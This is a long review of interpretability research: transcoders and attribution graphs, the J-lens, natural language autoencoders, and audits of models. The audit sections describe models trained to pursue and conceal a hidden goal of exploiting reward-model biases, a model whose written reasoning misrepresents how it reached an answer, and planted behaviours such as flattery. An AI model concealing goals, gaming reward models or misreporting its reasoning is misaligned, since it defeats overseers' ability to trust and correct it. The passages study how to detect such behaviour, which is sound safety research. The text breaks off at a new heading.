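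Some features are too specific to be useful on their own. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature fired on only some, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which one might say "during". Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but their features were more specific, which makes it harder to see when two prompts use the same mechanism. Grouping features by hand helps, but it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

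Even when a feature is active and important, its label may be wrong. This became clear from addition, where researchers can check a feature on every possible problem. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the answer's size, and together they produce 95. When the team suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would suggest 92. The team warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

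The team then examined the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found many mistakes in the labels it had based only on ordinary text. For example, one feature seemed to represent any sum ending in 5 but actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The team expected such mistakes to be worse for features involved in something like refusals, where there may be dozens of similar features and no complete set of problems to check them against.

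### Does the replacement work in the same way?

An attribution graph could also give a clear and complete account of the wrong computation. The replacement model may reach the same result as the original by different steps, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways. Reconstruction error doesn't measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the two models work by the same steps.

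In one of two tests of this, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. So the graph usually gives a fair idea of which features most affect which others.

The researchers then compared the models more broadly by making the same change to the internal activity of 18L and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspected this was partly because the local replacement can't rescale its activations the way 18L does.

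Larger CLTs did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and much worse on their size, even though they had lower reconstruction error and higher graph scores. The single-prompt experiments in the papers still mostly worked. They usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, which is a much easier test.

In August 2025, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. The original computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

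$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists found this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that fired on $p$ and produced $p$ as its output, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one dedicated feature fires than when three general ones do. The output was still correct, but the transcoder had memorised an example that the original model computes like any other.

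Olah described the result as very preliminary. In the same toy model, he largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the original's output responds to small changes in the input. He wrote that Anthropic was more concerned about unfaithfulness than about any other weakness of transcoders, because researchers can still learn true things from a faithful transcoder even if its explanations are needlessly complicated.

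CLTs may also be biased towards skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, demonstrates this with a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. The second layer uses those results to compute whether both pairs differ.

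The CLT reproduced the network's output perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer, according to the researchers' longer post on LessWrong. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. An analyst relying on the CLT would conclude that the network finds the answer in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the real second step.

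The sparsity penalty causes this. It is based on the length of everything a feature writes, joined into one vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the next layer, the total rises from 1 to $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. If a new feature in the next layer wrote that second vector instead, the total would rise to 2. The penalty is therefore lower when early features write the results of later steps than when those steps have their own features.

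The team looked for signs of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in separate transcoders the active features were spread evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma recalls the word "sell" in the text of a well-known software licence. The separate transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features made the model output "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

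The steering results suggest that the verb features correspond to something Gemma uses, but nobody knows the true mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right and that the intermediate step shown by the separate transcoders might not exist. They also acknowledge that a lookup table may be infeasible in a real model, which has far more than 16 possible inputs. As a fix, they proposed separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer. Someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers.

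If CLTs do tend to skip steps, the "Texas" step in Anthropic's Dallas graph is still fairly well supported, because the CLT included it despite that bias and it passed the swap test. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because the penalty favors shortcuts like this one even when the model doesn't use them.

### Use outside Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic released its tools for generating attribution graphs for open-weight models. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. By August, five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, had jointly written an overview of the method and its possible extensions. Lin (2025) announced the overview in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

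*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, concludes that CLTs can find interesting structure with limited human guidance. It also reports hints that different sparse models may break the same computation down in different ways, which is consistent with the disagreement over the software licence.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a model's own neurons can be sparse enough for tracing circuits, so a trained replacement may not be needed. Using neurons removes the risk that the replacement works differently from the original model. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons on reconstruction and interpretability in 18L.

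A CLT may also stop working properly when the model changes. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model's weights and kept using the CLT from before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so anyone who checked only completeness could easily have missed the problem. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about related, unedited facts.

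Further training the CLT on the edited model's activations, using general encyclopedia text, didn't restore the replacement score. Training a new CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen's team estimated that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

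## How have the labs tried to close the gaps, and what do they say remains?

Anthropic has extended attribution graphs to attention, so researchers can explain more of an existing model's computation. Most of the labs' other new methods change what researchers try to explain. OpenAI has trained small models that are easier to understand than ordinary ones, and Anthropic has built tools that read concepts from a model's activations without tracing how the model computed them.

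### Why some attribution graphs explained nothing

The original attribution graphs took attention patterns as given, but on many prompts the main question is why the model attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the missing information makes the graphs "useless" in such cases, and give examples from Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

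One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed a strong direct edge from "Sally" in the prompt to the output "Sally". So Haiku answered by attending to the earlier "Sally", but the graph didn't show why it attended to that word instead of another.

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph showed a direct edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. The same edge could appear whether a model picks "B" because 1945 is correct or because it always picks the middle option.

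### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. From each position in the text, a head gives a score to every position up to that point. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then copies information from those positions in proportion to their shares. In the standard design, the score is

$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W\, x_k$$

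Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that receives the information (the query side), $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position that may supply it (the key side), and $W$ is a table of the head's weights.

Kamath and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to write each residual stream as a sum of features, a constant $b_0$ and an error $e$. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s = \sum_i\sum_j f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\;d_i^{\top} W\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms containing } b_0 \text{ or } e$$

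Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features, one from each side. The researchers rank the terms by size to see which pairs made the head attend to a position.

The SAE's errors can do more harm in an attention score than in an ordinary reconstruction, because the score multiplies two imperfect descriptions. If features supply 80% of what a head reads on both the query and key sides, and errors supply the rest, then in the simplest case pairs of features account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score.

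Researchers also need to know which heads carry the influence from one feature to another. When the features are several layers apart, there are many possible routes. In a model with 12 heads per layer, for example, information can pass through any of the 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, which gives $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes across five layers. The team avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and the part that runs through attention is just a sum over that layer's heads.

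However, these edges also pass through the model's original MLP layers, which are nonlinear, so an edge may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt under study. The team had tried two other designs, but their errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the attention method recovered

The new method gave a much better explanation of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the second "Aunt", the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. "Sally" carries a feature for such names because other heads had already moved information to it from the first "Aunt". Those heads pair first names with the titles that come before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

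To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads. Haiku then predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to remove the features in roughly 3–10% of the heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

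On the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads attend to options that carry "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers checked this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They then looked at how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Features for the end of the war seemed to contribute, but error nodes hid the rest. The graph shows how Haiku selects the option it has marked as correct, but only part of how it recognises the right date.

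With this method, the team also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. When asked whether "The color of a banana is yellow?" is true, yes or no, Haiku answers "Yes". With "red" in place of "yellow", it answers "No". In both graphs, fairly similar features on "banana" led to the answer, and they didn't make clear why the answers differed. The answers differed because one group of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does when it doesn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads on the "yellow" prompt, the answer changed to "No".

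The same heads seem to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The team found no clear evidence in either case that Haiku first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question. An analyst who knew only which features were active could easily have assumed that it does.

These results explain steps that the earlier graphs left out. But they come from case studies, so we can't tell whether the share of prompts that yield satisfying insight has risen above a quarter. Kamath and colleagues also have no automatic way to determine why a head didn't attend somewhere else, which matters because positions compete for a head's attention. They left the role of word order for later work. One of their more detailed diagrams shows two separate pairs of features contributing to a single attention score, and they call even this diagram "a dramatic oversimplification".

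OpenAI's Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) were more critical. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they say that the method doesn't usually produce simple attention circuits, because of superposition across heads. They instead tried to train models whose parts are less entangled.

### Training a model that is easier to read

In an ordinary language model, almost all the weights are nonzero, so every neuron connects to almost everything in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

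The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it well with everything else fixed at its average activation. They call this part a circuit. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

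The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

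This explanation has no error nodes, doesn't take attention as given, and describes the model itself instead of a replacement trained to imitate it. The circuit can do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model fixed at average values, and removing only the circuit severely harms performance.

The team used the circuit for a nested-list task to predict a failure. To choose between one closing bracket and two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a high reconstruction score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict behaviour on new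 inputs and could have been wrong.

Even so, Gao and colleagues explained only a little of what their models do. They worked out three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and the team thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Some units also had other meanings when the models processed ordinary code.

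Later work looked at single weights instead of whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time. The same isn't true of ordinary models. This is a step towards explaining a whole model part by part, though only for models trained to have sparse weights.

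Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger can improve both, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than even GPT-2 XL has.

Gao and colleagues wrote that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also considered it infeasible to fully interpret existing frontier models with their method. They hoped to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3. Those models might show what kinds of circuits to look for in larger ones. But they acknowledged that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit any attempt at a complete explanation.

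The approach explains some behaviours almost completely, but in a specially trained sparse model rather than an existing one. To connect the results to existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark where it should have produced a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

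Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so explaining an ordinary model this way brings back reconstruction error. The team suggested explaining only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which might be useful in a safety case even if most of the model remained unexplained. So far they have shown only that bridges work for punctuation in a very small model.

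### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) announced a way to read some of a model's concepts without reconstructing the rest of its activity. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the model's vocabulary. An activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to produce "spider", immediately or later in the text.

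To find these directions at layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The model's matrix $W_U$ converts its final activation into a score for each token, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the layer-$\ell$ direction for one token. The averaging matters because the effect on a single prompt would mix a general tendency to produce a word with how the model is using the concept at that moment.

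There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. The paper therefore limits how many may be used at once. If $v_i$ is the direction for token $i$, the J-space is the set of all points of the form

$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i\,v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,\quad |S|\le k$$

where $S$ is any set of at most $k$ tokens. The researchers usually set $k$ no higher than 25, because about 25 directions were meaningfully active at a time in the layers where the lens worked best. They describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

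The J-space holds only a small part of the model's activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer tested, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. By that measure, it covers far less than an SAE. The paper argues that this small part has an unusually large influence on certain kinds of reasoning.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens finds it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

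These swaps don't show that the rest of the activation matters less, so the team tested this by finding a direction for each unstated concept without using the J-lens. They split each direction into the part inside the J-space, which typically had 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the team also kept that swap from changing the concept's strength in the J-space. In this test, variance explained was a poor guide to how much each part affected the answer.

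The effect was less reliable in a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were initially only weakly present in the lens. Results were worst for numbers, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

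### What lies outside the J-space

Much of a model's ordinary processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The model evidently had information about the language that the swap didn't change.

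Sometimes the relevant concept doesn't appear in the J-lens. Sonnet can continue a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires some record of line length. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while Sonnet did this, and swapping number directions had no effect on where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

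The team also suppressed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and standard multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explicitly doesn't claim that a model's undesirable behaviour would always pass through the J-space, and suggests that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it, as the line breaks do. An auditor who doesn't see a word such as "deceive" in the lens therefore has only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

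The lens may also miss some of what it is designed to find. It has directions only for concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper discusses extensions to longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, either because there is nothing there for it to find or because it doesn't work that early. In some layers, the model amplified certain SAE features more strongly than the J-lens directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens only partly captures the relevant representations.

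The J-lens makes only a small part of a model's activity easier to read. It is most useful when an auditor already has reason to think the model is working through intermediate steps it doesn't write down.

### Translating activations into text

The J-lens produces a list of words, whereas a method Anthropic published earlier, in May 2026, writes whole paragraphs about an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works like an SAE except that the activation has to pass through ordinary text instead of a list of features.

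Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, not for clear or true descriptions, so the verbalizer could learn a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To discourage this, the team first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude. This step alone gave a variance explained of about 30–40%, and further training raised it to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

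These figures are close to the 65% that Anthropic reported as a minimum for its SAEs in 2024, but they aren't directly comparable because the NLAs apply to different models and the team scales all activations to the same length before measuring the error. Even among the NLAs, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were.

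Some evidence suggests that the descriptions reflect information the model uses. The team gave Opus 4.6 the line of verse ending in "grab it", for which the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then added the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation. This produced the intended change about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

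Another experiment makes it less plausible that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The instructions to Opus mentioned a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference in the same way, Opus gave odd numbers more often. However, its original tendency to give even numbers was sensitive to small changes in the set-up, and the team couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

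The most serious problem is that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these occur at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat even as training improved reconstruction. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so the team recommends reading for repeated themes.

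Researchers can measure this error rate only for claims about the text, because they can check those against the text. They have no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends, which auditors most want to know. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

NLAs can miss things too. In an invented scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. This was partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement didn't mention the suspicion. The paper also raises the possibility that some information in a model can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour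 trained into it.

An NLA covers a fairly large share of the activity at one layer, but an auditor can't use it to identify which part of an activation led to a given sentence in the description, or what algorithm the model is following. The team therefore uses NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses, which it checks with other methods, including attribution graphs.

The compute required limits how much text researchers can examine this way. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. The team considers this impractical for much longer conversations, which are common in audits of production models.

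Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a simpler way to deal with long conversations. Researchers average the residual stream over each user or model turn, then train an SAE on the averages. In an early test on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged features over ordinary ones 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But averaging loses some of the specific detail. When Sonnet had to use the features to identify the right turn among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

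## What has interpretability found in audits of the labs' own models?

A method that explains only part of a model can still find a problem in that part. Anthropic tested this with what it calls an auditing game, in which it deliberately gave a model a problem and had four teams try to find it without knowing what it was. Three of the teams succeeded. In later tests, questioning the model in unusual ways often worked at least as well as interpretability. In its own audits, Anthropic typically uses interpretability to study worrying behaviour that it has already seen in a model's responses.

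### A model with a secret goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) described the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model under investigation had learned to give responses that flawed reward models score highly. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, in place of human judges. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the language model can learn to exploit it.

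The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described about 50 biases of reward models. They then trained it to act on all but five of these biases. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model also became more likely to act on the five untrained biases, so it seems to have learned a general goal of pleasing reward models in addition to particular habits. The researchers also penalised any mention of the biases during training, and the model kept its goal secret when asked.

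The teams didn't know the goal, but the interpretability work had an advantage because the training data for the game's sparse autoencoder (SAE) included the invented documents, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The SAE therefore had a good chance of learning features for the biases those documents describe.

Sam Marks, the auditing-game paper's first author, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact words, had proved a good alternative to SAEs. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. He took this almost entirely as a reason to think interpretability as a whole is less important, not as a mark against SAEs in particular. The search probably worked so well because the invented documents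 spelled out the biases. If a goal arose without any documents describing it, there would be less to find.

Two unusual ways of prompting the model also gave clues about its biases. Clues appeared in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant. If samples are independent, an auditor would have about an even chance of seeing a clue after 58 user messages or 6 third-person texts.

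### How the goal affected the model's answers

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features on the same model. They trained the transcoder on text that included the invented documents but no dialogues. In that text, one feature fired almost only on mentions of the fictional study or its biases.

The team then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100. Without the formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

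So the model represented the biases even when a question had nothing to do with them. The team thinks training tied the goal to the assistant character that the model plays, and suggests that auditors look for features with this pattern in other models. Auditors then wouldn't have to guess which prompt brings out a problem. However, some features are presumably active in every conversation for ordinary reasons, such as marking the text as a dialogue, and auditors would have to tell these apart from the worrying ones.

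A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so the researchers traced the bias features in attribution graphs and then suppressed them. One untrained bias was a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. Suppressing the features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

In another test, a user asked for the top law schools. The model listed some and then changed the subject. In 42% of 50 samples, it told the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

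In the third example, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the effect came from other paths, including features for things like herbs that directly promoted "chocolate". Training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, and the model had apparently learned this as a separate habit.

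Pushing the bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the features had some influence. But an auditor who assumed that they explained every biased answer would have been wrong about this one. Removing a hidden goal may also leave habits that the model learned while pursuing it.

Unlike the teams in the game, Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal and which behaviours to examine. Their study shows how a known goal affects a model's answers, which is easier than finding an unknown goal.

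The same applies to their study of a calculation by Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose written reasoning misrepresented how it got its answer. The user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and said the result was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features involved, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8.

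The researchers also changed the user's answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. That test requires no access to the model's internals and would reveal the same dependence on the hint, but not the division Haiku performed. The team acknowledges that it had a clear guess about what it would find, so the example doesn't represent harder audits where nobody knows what to expect. The graph also didn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method couldn't explain attention.

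### Repeating the game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play it, with access to chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on their early ideas, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

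Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the agents winning the game. But the team had used the same game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model. They also made mistakes that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help a human auditor as much.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the original model, made by training Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents. Their training made it better at hiding its goal than the original was. Having it write the user's next message or a text in the third person now revealed almost nothing. Even an automated questioner given information about the biases almost never got it to admit to them.

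The researchers then tried an SAE from Goodfire that had never been trained on the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across many prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these features fired where the model's response showed a bias, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. It also fired on the documents describing the biases.

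Encouragingly, an SAE trained on the original Llama had a feature that tracked behaviour added later. But in the original model, the feature fired mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms and some text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label from that model could easily have ignored it. The researchers already knew about the biases when they recognised the feature's importance. They didn't run a new auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

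### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One hidden goal is too small a sample for deciding which tools work, so *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests them on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious in ordinary conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising Anthropic researchers excessively, appear only in certain contexts.

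The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. They planted the behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They taught concealment using either examples of good answers alone or good answers together with confessions to avoid. Models that were also shown confessions to avoid confessed less often.

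The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each tool and model, so each overall success rate is based on 896 attempts. The scoring is generous because an auditor with ten suspicions about a real model would still have to find out which was correct.

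Five of the tools used the model's internals:

- An SAE reported which features were active on 50 general questions, after a filter had removed positions where the features seemed unrelated.
- The "logit lens" converted a middle layer's activations into the words they most favoured.
- An activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations, produced descriptions in ordinary language.
- Honesty steering added a direction to the activations that was supposed to make the model more honest.
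- A second form of steering used the difference between a response that began with words likely to prompt a confession and one that began normally.

The other tools only changed how the agent prompted the model. With prefilling, for example, the agent wrote the first words of the response and the model continued from there. In the most successful versions, another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent and returned all the results.

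| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

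SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles and steering based on confessions were the best internal tools, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But the internal tools did worse than the best prompting tools on every type of model.

How much they helped depended on the model's training:

| Source of the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average effect of internal tools |
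|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Good answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good answers and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good answers and confessions | −3.8 points |

The only clear benefit was on the easiest models to audit. On the hardest models, whose behaviour came from conversations and which had learned to avoid confessing, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is a weakness of auditing in general, not just of interpretability. It is also unclear which of the four types most resembles a frontier model that developed a problem by itself.

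The SAEs in this test came from the original Llama, not from the altered models, which may partly explain why they helped so little. In the earlier game, where interpretability was a key tool, the SAE had been trained on documents about the hidden goal. Other changes between the tests, including the base model and the agent, might also explain the difference.

SAEs did make a large difference in one case, where a model had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents and had been trained to conceal it using only examples of good answers. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of governments gave it topics to ask about. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

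None of the internal tools helped the agent find that one model praised only Anthropic researchers. But when the model had to write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different labs, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 on another.

### Finding a clue is not enough

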